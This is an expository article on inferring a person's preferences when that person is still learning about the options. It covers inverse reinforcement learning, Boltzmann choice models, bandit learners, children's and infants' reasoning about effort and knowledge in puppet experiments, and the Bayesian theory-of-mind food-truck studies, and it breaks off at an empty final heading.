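# Inferring preferences from people who are still learning about their environment

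## What a choice reveals when the chooser is still learning

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists apply it to records of purchases, psychologists to the choices of children and adults in experiments, and computer scientists to people who demonstrate a task to a machine. The usual methods assume that the person already knows the options and errs only at random. That is often false, as when a newcomer to a city has not yet tried its cafes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user samples several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best. Her viewing record from that period reflects both her tastes and her curiosity.

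The demonstrator is the person or program that acts, and the observer is whoever infers the demonstrator's preferences. This section covers what the observer can conclude while the demonstrator is still learning, and whether that learning makes the inference harder or easier.

### Rewards, policies and values

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number representing how much the demonstrator wants it. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. The usual mathematical setting, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of situations ("states"), a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

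The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Walking to a bus stop may bring no reward itself but still have a high Q-value, because the bus goes to the beach. Later rewards usually count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps later is worth about 0.86 now. Q* denotes the Q-value under the best possible policy.

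If a theory held that people always take the action with the highest Q-value, a single slip would refute it. Boltzmann-rational choice makes slips possible and big slips rare:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every available action a′.

The number β sets how reliably the chooser picks the higher-valued option. At β = 0 she picks at random. With two options whose values differ by 1, she takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% of the time at β = 5.

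Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this reasoning backwards, from actions to rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of those states would explain the choice. They concluded that the observer should hold a probability distribution over reward functions and not settle on one.

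### Bayes' rule for someone who already knows

Their method starts from a prior, P(R), which is how plausible each reward function R was before anyone watched. Each observed action then raises or lowers that plausibility:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Each factor after the prior is the Boltzmann formula with the Q* for R. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

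Multiplying the factors like this is legitimate only if each action is independent of the earlier ones given R. Ramachandran and Amir state that this requires an expert who is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and whose policy does not change in response to earlier steps. The expert may have learned the policy by trial and error, but must have finished learning before the observations begin. Such a demonstrator is stationary. These assumptions remain standard. For example, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the expert's actions as independent given the optimal Q-values and uses the Boltzmann formula for each one.

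### Bandits, regret and exploration

The simplest setting in which a person has something to learn is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The chooser faces several options, or "arms", whose average payoffs she does not know, and picks one in each round. She sees only the payoff of the arm she picked, so she has to explore, which means choosing some arms in order to learn about them. Slivkins illustrates this in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) by asking how someone who always chooses arm 1 would know whether arm 2 is better.

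A chooser who explores gives up some reward. Her regret is the reward she would have collected by always taking the best arm, minus what her actual choices yield on average. If the best arm yields 0.8 per round and another yields 0.5, thirty rounds on the worse arm add 9 to her regret. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Her total regret may keep growing, but only more slowly than the number of rounds.

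An explorer and a careless chooser can look identical because both sometimes pick an option that is not the best by their own current estimate. The explorer gains information this way, while the careless chooser's error, called decision noise, serves no purpose. Psychologists have designed laboratory games to tell the two apart, but the Boltzmann formula does not separate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that Boltzmann rationality models only a limited ability to pick the best option, not learning or exploration. When they use it for a learner, they replace the true rewards in the formula with her current estimates and add the condition that these estimates approach the truth over time.

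### Bayes' rule for someone who is still learning

An observer of a learner therefore needs a learner model, which is an assumption about how the person updates her estimates and how she chooses from them. The updating can be elaborate. Murphy works through a Bayesian chooser who counts the successes and failures of each arm, where an arm either pays or does not. If she starts out treating every payoff rate as equally likely and then sees three successes and one failure, she expects the arm to pay two times in three. Updating can also be crude, as it is for someone who remembers only whether the last visit was good.

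Whatever the model, it changes Bayes' rule in one place. The observer scores each choice by the policy that the person would hold after her own past experience:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × π(a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the person's history up to round t, including her choices and their outcomes. The choices are no longer independent, because each one depends on earlier outcomes and so carries information about them.

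The observer usually cannot see the outcomes a person learns from. A film service knows which films a user opened but not how much she enjoyed them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, call this the inverse bandit problem, in which the observer must recover the payoffs from only the sequence of arms the person pulled. Most bandit research concerns how to play well, and the inverse problem has had much less attention, according to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025).

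The gap looks fatal, because the formula needs hₜ and half of hₜ is missing. The way round it is to let each candidate reward function supply the missing half. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, set this out as a procedure. The observer keeps one simulated learner for every candidate R, all starting from the same initial estimates. When a new stretch of behaviour comes in, the observer

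1. computes how probable it was under each simulated learner's current policy,
2. multiplies that into the plausibility of the corresponding R,
3. fills in the rewards that the person would have received if R were true, and
4. lets each simulated learner update on those rewards before the next stretch arrives.

Only a candidate whose simulated learner would have behaved much like the real person keeps its plausibility.

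Step 3 is straightforward if R determines the outcome exactly. If outcomes also depend on chance, each R is compatible with many histories, and the observer has to add up the probability of the choices over all of them, weighting each history by its probability under R. Twenty rounds with two possible outcomes each give more than a million histories, though for some simple learners the sum splits into parts that are easy to compute.

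### Two cafes

Suppose an office worker buys coffee at one of two cafes, A or B, on each of five days. An observer sees which cafe she chooses but not how she reacts to the coffee. There is only one state, so the Q-value of a cafe is its reward. She goes to A on the first day and B on the next four.

If we first treat her as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who knows both cafes, the rewards that best fit her four visits to B in five days give B a probability of 4/5. The odds are then 4 to 1. Since the odds equal exp(β × the reward gap), the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of B. Only the product of β and the gap affects her behaviour, so with β = 2 the same five days would give a gap of about 0.69. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change her choice probabilities, so the observer can't tell whether she loves both cafes or barely tolerates them.

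Now suppose she follows a very simple learning rule in which she returns to the same cafe after a good visit and goes to the other after a bad one. Chan and colleagues discuss this rule, known as win-stay-lose-shift, and show that with payoffs of 0 or 1 each choice exactly encodes the payoff before it. Suppose also that each cafe is either always good or always bad to her. She left A after one visit, so she disliked it. She came back to B on the third day, so she liked it. The last two visits add no information, because she was bound to return once she liked B on day two. We can tell from this reading whether she likes each cafe, whereas the Boltzmann reading gave only a difference between them.

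The two readings differ more sharply when the visits are A, A, A, A, A. If she is a Boltzmann chooser, the visits suggest a strong preference for A over B. Widening the gap between the two always makes five visits to A more probable, so only the prior keeps the estimated gap finite. If she is a learner, the visits show that she liked A on the first day but give no information about B, which she never tried.

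The two readings are easier to compare if both start from the same prior. Let a good cafe be worth 1 and a bad one 0, and let all four combinations of good and bad be equally likely at the outset, so that each cafe has a 50% chance of being good. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Visits | Reading | Chance that A is good | Chance that B is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, B, B | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 25% | 75% |
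| A, B, B, B, B | Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 100% |
| A, A, A, A, A | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 88% | 12% |
| A, A, A, A, A | Win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 50% |

The 12% figure is the worrying one. An observer who mistakes a learner for an expert becomes fairly sure that B is bad without any evidence about B. If that observer then recommends cafes, they will leave B out.

The 50% in the last row holds beyond the toy rule, for any learner who judges a cafe only by her own visits to it, because her choices would then have been equally probable whether B was good or bad. It doesn't hold if she knows something about B from elsewhere. If a friend had described B to her, or she had looked through the window, staying away would be evidence against B.

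The claim that the last two visits to B add nothing is less robust, because it assumes that each cafe is reliably good or bad. If each cafe instead pleases her with some unknown probability, with all values equally likely beforehand, the later visits do add information. The observer expects B to please her 2/3 of the time after A, B, B, and 4/5 of the time after A, B, B, B, B. After five visits to A, the estimate for B is still 1/2, as before.

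The two readings also differ in whether order matters. The Boltzmann reading gives the same gap of ln 4 for B, B, A, B, B, because it uses only the totals. Under the strict learner rule that sequence is impossible, because her return to B on the second day shows that she liked it, and she would not then leave it on the third. Real people sometimes leave an option they like, so an observer who applies a rule like this to them has to allow for occasional exceptions.

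Five days of visits provide only limited evidence about which model to use. At its best fit, the Boltzmann model gives the sequence A, B, B, B, B a probability of about 0.08. The learner model gives it 0.5, since the first cafe is a coin toss and the rest follows, so the evidence favours the learner model by about six to one. For five visits to A, the evidence favours the Boltzmann model by two to one. This is the case where the choice of model matters most for inferring the person's preference for B, and the slightly favoured model would mislead an observer if the person is a learner.

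### Three things a person may not know

The office worker was uncertain about her own reward because she did not know whether she would like the coffee at B. Chan and colleagues study this kind of uncertainty, using the example of someone who rearranges a desk to see which layout suits them. Treating her choice this way assumes that she has a fixed preference to discover. Chan and colleagues also note that preferences can change with experience. Acquiring a taste for bitter coffee by drinking it differs from discovering a taste she already had.

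A chooser may instead not know the current state of the world. Suppose she knows that she prefers place B to place A, but goes to A because she wrongly believes that B is closed today. Her visit is evidence about her belief, and an observer who ignores that belief will mistake it for evidence about her taste. To evaluate her choice correctly, the observer has to average the value of each action over the states she thinks possible. Murphy describes the general setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the chooser assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates it with every observation.

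Or she may not know what her actions cause. She wants B, boards a bus she believes will take her there, and gets off outside A. Her choice makes sense given the bus map she has in mind, but an observer who assumes she knows the true map will find it foolish, even with the right reward function. The observer therefore has to compute Q-values from the transition probabilities she believes in. Giles and Chan point out that this kind of ignorance does not arise in a bandit, where the player has only payoffs to learn, and they use demonstrators who do not know the dynamics either.

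The three are mathematically similar. Murphy notes that unknown parameters can be treated as one more hidden state, so the same belief updating covers them all. They differ in what the observer can know independently. An observer can check whether B is open and look up the bus route, and so can often work out what the person must have seen and learned. But the worker's enjoyment of the coffee is what the observer is trying to infer, so the observer has to consider each possible answer and work out what she would have learned if it were true.

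Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Giles and Chan give three examples. A robot operator gets quicker as she comes to understand how the machine moves, so at first she is ignorant of what her actions cause. A listener cannot know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it, so she is ignorant of reward. A person labelling images misunderstands the instructions at first. She is learning what somebody else wants, so her early labels are weak evidence of her own preferences or that other person's.

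## How people infer likes from effort and knowledge

People constantly infer each other's preferences without a formal learner model, and psychologists have asked what mental model they use. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people, from early childhood on, assume that others weigh reward against effort and pick the best balance. Someone who sees a choice then reasons backwards to the rewards and efforts that would explain it. The theory describes how people think others decide, which may differ from how others really decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it to our everyday sense of physics, which is oversimplified but good enough for catching a ball.

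### Reward minus effort

In this theory, the utility of a plan is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of its actions. A person chooses the plan with the highest utility, or does nothing if every plan has negative utility.

Suppose a woman can take an apple from a low shelf for 1 unit of effort or climb to an orange for 5. If she takes the apple, the apple's reward minus 1 is at least the orange's reward minus 5, so the orange is worth at most 4 more to her than the apple. She may still like oranges better. If she climbs for the orange, it must be worth at least 4 more to her than the apple.

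Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for mistakes with the Boltzmann formula, writing κ for 1/β, and apply Bayes' rule to pairs of reward and cost functions. In the fruit example, suppose κ = 1 and the observer knows the efforts. She thinks the orange is equally likely to be worth 6 less than the apple, 3 less, the same, 3 more or 6 more. She therefore starts with a 40% chance of a preference for the orange, 40% for the apple and 20% for indifference.

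| What the woman takes | Effort for orange and apple | Chance she prefers oranges | Chance she prefers apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 5 and 1 | 98% | under 1% |
| Apple | 5 and 1 | 22% | 52% |
| Orange | equal | 78% | 2% |
| Apple | equal | 2% | 78% |

The climb turns a fairly good guess about oranges into near certainty, while the easy apple barely supports a preference for apples.

Turning something down suggests that a person doesn't value it much if getting it would take little effort, but if it would take a lot of effort, they might still value it highly. Even two-year-olds seem to understand this. The 2016 paper describes an experiment in which one puppet made a toy play music on the first try and another needed several attempts. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the one that had needed several attempts to be nicer.

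The options a person rejects are also evidence of what they like. Choosing an orange from a bowl with four kinds of fruit is stronger evidence of liking oranges than choosing it over an apple alone. Jern, Lucas and Kemp study how adults reason backward from choices to preferences, which they call inverse decision-making.

An observer can't determine both the reward and the cost from a single choice. If Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies, find the wall trivial, or even enjoy jumping. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that people first interpret actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and give up that interpretation only when it can't explain the behaviour. The observer's conclusion therefore depends heavily on their prior, as it did for the two cafes.

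### Puppets, boxes and treats

In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments with 96 five- and six-year-olds to test whether children reason this way.

In the first experiment, a puppet called Ernie saw a banana and a slice of watermelon on a short box and took the banana. Then the experimenter moved the banana to a tall box, which Ernie found tiring to climb, and he took the watermelon. He had now chosen each fruit once, so counting his choices would not reveal a favourite. Twelve of 16 children said he liked the banana more. In a control condition, the treats stood on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to get, and 7 of 16 children picked the corresponding treat. This makes it less likely that children just name whichever treat moved.

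The second experiment tested whether children infer costs from rewards. Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, and Grover liked both equally. Both took the cookie when the two treats were on the short box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall one. Neither puppet tried to climb the tall box. The experimenter then asked which puppet could not climb. Grover had no reason to climb, so his choice doesn't show whether he could. Cookie Monster gave up the treat he preferred, which suggests that he couldn't. Twelve of 16 children named Cookie Monster. In a version with clovers and daisies, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 named Grover.

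In the other two experiments children had to set up an informative test themselves. A puppet's choice shows whether he can climb only if his favourite treat is on the tall box, because he will take it from the short box either way. Fourteen of 16 children put the favourite on the tall box. Parents often keep treats out of reach, so the children might have been copying that habit. In the last experiment, therefore, the treats were already in place, and children chose which of two puppets with opposite tastes to send in. Twelve of 16 sent the one whose favourite was on the tall box.

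The groups are small, and guessing would give 12 or more right answers out of 16 about 4% of the time, so no single result would be strong evidence on its own. The consistency across quite different questions is more persuasive. But the children only had to tell two levels of liking or ability apart. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues leave open whether children can distinguish finer levels, or infer how hard something is for a person and how rewarding it is at the same time.

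### Ten-month-olds

Liu and Spelke (2017) ask whether early knowledge about other people captures the hidden causes of behaviour or only its visible regularities. Liu (2021) raises a related doubt, because the evidence for the full calculus comes from children and adults, who have had years of experience that infants lack.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *What's worth the effort*, tested whether ten-month-olds infer likes from effort. In an animation, a red ball with a face responded to calls from two other characters. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first character, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. The ball approached and refused each character equally often, but the barriers it jumped and refused implied that it valued the second more. The barriers then disappeared, and the ball went to one of the two characters.

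Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. The 24 infants in this experiment looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the ball went to the character it had worked less for, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the other. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

A higher jump is also a longer path, so the infants might have learned only that the ball takes longer trips to one character, with no notion of effort. A second experiment with 24 new infants therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of equal length but different steepness. The infants again looked longer at the less valued choice, but only slightly (30.5 seconds versus 27.1, p = 0.040 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction). The effect came entirely from the infants who saw the less valued choice first. The others looked at both choices for about 34.6 seconds.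 The evidence is much stronger when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.003), so the ramp experiment extends the first result but is weak evidence by itself.

### Distance, frequency and other shortcuts

Counting choices is the easiest shortcut to rule out, because so many of these experiments hold frequency constant. Ernie took each fruit once, the red ball approached each character equally often, and Grover and Cookie Monster did exactly the same things. In all three, counting would have revealed no difference in preference.

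In one study, 20-month-olds watched someone pull three toy frogs in a row out of a box of mostly ducks, and concluded that she preferred frogs. They didn't conclude this when the box held mostly frogs, although she took the same number. In the 2016 paper, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain this by effort too, since picking out rare frogs takes time and attention, and someone who didn't care would take whatever came to hand.

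Distance is harder to rule out. The ramps control for path length, but they must still differ in steepness and height for one to be harder to climb than another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants saw a person switch on a light with her head. Infants copied this more often when her hands had been free than when they had been occupied. Path length can't explain that, but a sense that she had passed up an easier way can. Even so, the 2016 paper concedes that only experiments that set length, time, straightness and energy directly against each other could establish whether infants have one general measure of cost.

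Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) varied danger instead of effort in *What Could Go Wrong*. Their character jumped over trenches of equal width but different depth, so each jump took the same effort but a fall into a deeper trench would be worse. Six- and seven-year-olds, like the 108 adults, expected her to prefer shallow trenches. But when asked how much she wanted the object on the far side, the children did not give higher answers for deeper trenches, and the adults adjusted their answers less than when they predicted her next choice. Predicting a choice from a known preference seems to be easier than inferring the preference from the choice.

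### When the chooser does not know

So far the puppets knew their own tastes and could see the boxes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' basic formulas also assume perfect information, but the theory has to go further, because people can only act on the rewards and costs they expect. The quantity that a chooser maximises becomes

expected utility = expected reward − expected cost.

Suppose the woman believed that the orange was as easy to reach as the apple, and discovered the climb only after choosing. Her choice no longer shows that the orange is worth at least 4 more to her, only that she expected to like it at least as much as the apple. If she had never tasted an orange, her choice doesn't even show that she likes oranges.

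Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, tested in seven experiments whether four- and five-year-olds make this allowance. They used two fruits that few of the children would know, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet had tasted both fruits and the other had never seen them. Each puppet picked a rambutan and took a bite, then one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!" All 16 children said that the puppet who knew the fruits was the one who said "Yum!" A child who took every choice as a sign of liking would have had no way to decide between the puppets.

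The answer is also correct by Bayes' rule. Suppose each fruit has a 50% chance of pleasing a given puppet. A puppet who knows both fruits will pick one she likes unless she dislikes both, so she has a 75% chance of enjoying her pick. The newcomer has a 50% chance. If exactly one of them enjoyed her pick, the odds are 3 to 1 that it was the puppet who knew the fruits.

Children could also reverse the inference. When told only which puppet had said "Yum!" and which had said "Yuck!", 12 of 16 picked the one who said "Yuck!" as the one who had not known the taste. A repeat with 16 new children gave the same count. The experimenters then left out the exclamations and said only that one puppet had changed her mind after the first bite, and 15 of 16 children thought this was the newcomer. When they instead knew which puppet had changed her mind and had to say who was new to the fruit, 13 of 16 picked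 that puppet.

Children reasoned similarly about effort. A tomato sat at the top of a long staircase behind a red door, and an ear of corn lay directly behind a yellow door. Two puppets chose the tomato, but only one had peeked and seen the stairs. Of 16 children, 14 said that this puppet was the one who really liked tomatoes.

In one further task, 14 of 16 children thought that a puppet who took the stairs to a tomato, when an identical one was within reach, had not known about the stairs. In another, 13 of 16 thought that a puppet who discovered the stairs after choosing was the one who changed her mind.

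One weakness of the staircase results is that children may favour the puppet who peeks because it is busier. In the control conditions, the experimenters moved the stairs to the other door or made them irrelevant. Children then chose the corresponding puppet 9, 10 and 8 times out of 16, which is close to chance, but none of the three differences between test and control was statistically significant (p = 0.11, 0.22 and 0.14). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that a child who always favoured the busy puppet would have beaten chance in both conditions. That is true, but failing to beat chance in a group of 16 is weak evidence of guessing. Adding the three tasks together is rough, since the tasks differ, but it gives 41 of 48 in the tests and 27 of 48 in the controls. A gap this large would arise by chance well under once in a hundred times.

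A deeper objection is that the children may be following a rule that ignorant people get things wrong, without knowing anything about expected utility. A 1996 experiment by Ruffman suggested such a rule, since children thought that somebody who didn't know the colour of a hidden sweet would certainly name the wrong one. The "Yum!" and "Yuck!" tasks can't settle this, because children would expect the newcomer to get the bad fruit under either account.

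One of the staircase controls does separate the rule from expected utility. In it, the stairs were behind the door with the corn, so the tomato was the easy option, and both puppets took it. Under the rule, the ignorant puppet must have been wrong about where the stairs were and believed she was choosing the hard option, so she would be the one who really liked tomatoes. Only 7 of 16 children chose her. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also fitted both accounts to the children's answers in all the experiments. Expected utility was over a thousand times more likely when they estimated inattention from the children's memory checks, but only 12 times more likely when each account was given the amount of noise that fitted best. The smaller figure is safer to rely on.

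Children fell short of adults in the same control. Adults who took an online version sensibly chose the ignorant puppet, because she went for what she liked, while the puppet who had peeked might only have been avoiding the stairs. Seeing this requires keeping several explanations of one choice in mind, which the children didn't manage.

Children at this age seem to have a crude model of a learner. When a knowledgeable puppet and a newcomer make the same choice, children infer that the first likes what it chose and the second is guessing, and they expect the newcomer to change its mind after a bite. The model includes beliefs about one's own tastes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues noted that computational models of the time left these out, including one that infers a student's beliefs and desires from his walk past food trucks. It is unknown how early children develop this understanding of learners.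 The 2016 paper suggests that infants may begin by assuming that everyone knows exactly how much effort things take and how good they are. The animation with the barriers can't test this, because nothing in it suggests that the red ball might be mistaken.

### What it means to go and look

*Beliefs about desires* (Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, 2015), the earliest report of the fruit experiments, raises the possibility that children expect newcomers to enjoy exploring for its own sake. If so, children may see a newcomer's switch from rambutan to another fruit as a sign of curiosity rather than dislike.

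To allow for this, an observer has to recognize that people will spend effort to get information. *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) tested whether preschoolers recognize this. A strong puppet lifted a box easily and a weak one struggled. The experimenter then offered each puppet the chance to lift a second box and find out what was underneath, and both declined. If lifting takes 1 unit of effort for the strong puppet and 5 for the weak one, the strong puppet's refusal means that the information was worth less than 1 unit to her, most likely because she already had it. The weak puppet may have been curious but found the lifting too much effort. Of 48 four- and five-year-olds, 36 said that the strong puppet already knew what was in the box.

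In a version with another 48 children, both puppets agreed to lift the box, and 32 of the children said that the weak puppet was the one who had really wanted to know what was under it. Neither puppet said anything about liking the object, a toy duck. The children were judging a desire for knowledge, which is easy to confuse with a desire for the object when an explorer reaches for something new.

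Children might simply think that strong puppets know more. Aboody and colleagues tested this by asking other children the same questions without offering the puppets the second box. Sixteen of 24 still said that the strong puppet knew, which was not significantly different from the main experiment (p = 0.46), so this assumption could explain much of the first result. The second result holds up better, because only 10 of 24 said that the weak puppet wanted to know when she had not lifted the box (p = 0.046). Aboody and colleagues then compared the two explanations across all four data sets. The explanation based on costs and information did better by a factor of about 20 when they averaged over how reliably children answer. It did better in only 67% of the individual settings they tried, so the evidence for it is good but not conclusive.

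Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* that ignorant people often ignore information that takes too much effort to get, and knowledgeable people often check what they already know when checking is easy. Adults therefore can't tell whether someone is knowledgeable just from whether that person looks for information. They also have to consider how much effort looking would take.

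In a 2025 thesis, Varga studied this question in infants. They looked longer when someone chose the less informative of two actions that took the same effort, as if they had expected that person to search efficiently. Varga also tested whether children represent another person's uncertainty as a set of possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out. Four-year-olds may do this, but the evidence for infants was inconclusive.

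## Inferring beliefs and desires from someone who goes to look

In the staircase experiments, the experimenter told the children which puppet had peeked. Outside the laboratory, an observer often has to interpret the looking itself, as when someone walks to a restaurant, glances at the menu and turns back. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how people do this. Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and in the model an observer infers both at once using Bayes' rule. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compares the model with more alternative models and adds a second experiment.

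### Six possible rankings

A student leaves her office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. From her door she sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. She walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat at the Korean truck.

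Her final choice alone would suggest that Korean food is her favourite, but her route suggests that it isn't. Ignoring ties, she could rank the three trucks in six ways.

- She passed the Korean truck to look elsewhere, so it is not her favourite. That removes the two rankings with Korean first.
- She turned back from the Lebanese truck, so she prefers Korean to Lebanese. That removes Lebanese–Korean–Mexican, Lebanese–Mexican–Korean and Mexican–Lebanese–Korean.

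The only remaining ranking is Mexican first, then Korean, then Lebanese, so her favourite is a truck that never appeared. She must also have thought there was a fair chance it was behind the building.

How much the observer learns depends on what she finds there:

| What the student does | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|
| Finds the Lebanese truck, returns to the Korean | One: Mexican, Korean, Lebanese |
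| Finds the Lebanese truck, eats there | Three: all those with Lebanese above Korean |
| Finds the far spot empty, returns to the Korean | Four: all those without Korean first |
| Goes straight to the Korean truck | Six, with Korean more likely to be first |

The last row is the least informative, since a student who prefers Mexican food may still skip the walk if it is too long or if she doubts that the Mexican truck has come.

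### Strong wishes and strong expectations

A detour can mean that someone badly wants something or that they are confident of finding it. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who crosses the campus to a library and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

Suppose the student ranks the Lebanese truck last. Let p be the probability she gives to the Mexican truck being behind the building, and g how much more she values Mexican food than Korean. If the detour adds a cost c whatever she finds, looking is worthwhile when

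p × g > c.

Suppose the observer thinks g is either 6 or 20 and p is 10%, 50% or 90%, with all six combinations equally likely. If the student makes a detour that costs 4, three combinations remain possible: a gap of 20 with p at 50% or 90%, and a gap of 6 with p at 90%. The chance that she strongly prefers Mexican food rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the average value of p rises from 50% to 77%. The two inferences are now linked, so if the observer then learns that she gave the truck only an even chance, her preference must be the strong one. A detour that costs 12 would leave only the combination of the strong preference and the 90% expectation.

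In the 2011 experiment, people's ratings of the student's desires and beliefs also shifted with how far she had to walk before she could see the hidden spot, in the direction the model predicted.

### The full model

The full model replaces the inequality with a plan for the entire walk. The campus is a grid on which the student can move one cell, stay where she is or eat. Each action costs 1, and eating brings a reward that depends on the truck. The planning problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, because she does not know where all the trucks are. At every step the model

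1. works out what she can see, which is everything in a direct line of sight from her cell, with a small probability that she overlooks something,
2. updates her belief about where the trucks are, and
3. chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax.

The belief update is

bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) × bₜ₋₁(y),

where y is one possible arrangement of the trucks, xₜ is her position and oₜ is what she sees. If she began by thinking that the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck and nothing at all were equally likely behind the building, each has probability 1/3 until she turns the corner. Then the Lebanese truck goes to nearly 1.

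In the Boltzmann formula, the Q-value now depends on her belief as well as her position. Walking round the building can therefore have a high value because of what she might find, so the model needs no separate reward for looking.

The observer runs all this in reverse. For a single action, writing D for her desires, V for what she sees, S for the actual situation, and B₀ and B₁ for her beliefs before and after seeing it, Bayes' rule gives

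P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

The last factor is the observer's prior, and the others are the probabilities of her view in that situation, of her new belief given that view, and of her action given that belief and her desires. For a whole walk, the observer repeats the calculation at every step and keeps the combinations of initial belief and reward function that make the path probable.

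This is easier than the two-cafe case because the student already knows her own tastes and the observer can work out from the map what she saw.

### Sixteen observers

The participants were 17 people from a pool of volunteers at MIT, one of whom was excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. They watched short animations and rated on a 7-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly she had believed, before setting out, that the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing was behind the building. The 78 scenarios varied her starting point, the buildings, the trucks and her path. In five of them, her route was so indirect that no belief or desire would make it sensible, so Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed only the other 73. People do sometimes act against their own plans, for instance by giving in to temptation on the way, but the model does not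 account for this.

The table gives the correlations between each model and the average ratings, always on scenarios that had not served to fit the model's parameters.

| Model | What it assumes | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Planning with incomplete knowledge | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
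| MotionHeuristic | No planning, only movement towards or away from each truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief does moderately well on desires because people usually walk towards what they want. It fails on beliefs because it cannot represent a mistaken one. Another model in the 2011 paper, in which the student has beliefs but never updates them, scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

The model's high fit for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on about seven patterns rather than 73 distinct scenarios. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios no longer correlated with the desire ratings (r = 0.07). Belief ratings did vary within types, and the model captured some of that variation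 (r = 0.28).

MotionHeuristic, with ten fitted weights for simple movement cues, matched people's belief judgments as well as the full model did. This also weakens the case for the full model. But MotionHeuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it separated only two broad cases.

Both papers describe 17 participants, 6 women and 11 men, with one man excluded, so they almost certainly share one set of data and don't count as two confirmations. The 2011 analysis covered 54 of the 78 scenarios because many participants had found the animations that stopped halfway confusing. It gave 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs.

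### Working out what she must have seen

In the second experiment of 2017, 176 people online had the opposite task. They knew the student's preferences but not where the food carts stood. She liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The carts stood to the north, west and east, and the Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed. Six arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed gave 24 possible worlds.

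On one path the student looks north, goes to look west, then returns north and eats. The north cart cannot be Afghani, because she would have eaten there immediately if it was open and could not have eaten there later if it was closed. She never checked the east, so by then she knew that it held nothing better. Her path makes sense only if the Burmese cart was in the north and she found the Afghani cart closed in the west, which leaves the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement.

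Over 19 paths, the full model's correlation with the average judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.46 for NoCost and 0.61 for MotionHeuristic, even though MotionHeuristic now had 48 fitted weights. These results are better evidence against an explanation based on simple movement cues than those of the first experiment, because the full model needed no new components for a question it was not designed to answer.

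### Recognising that someone wants to find out

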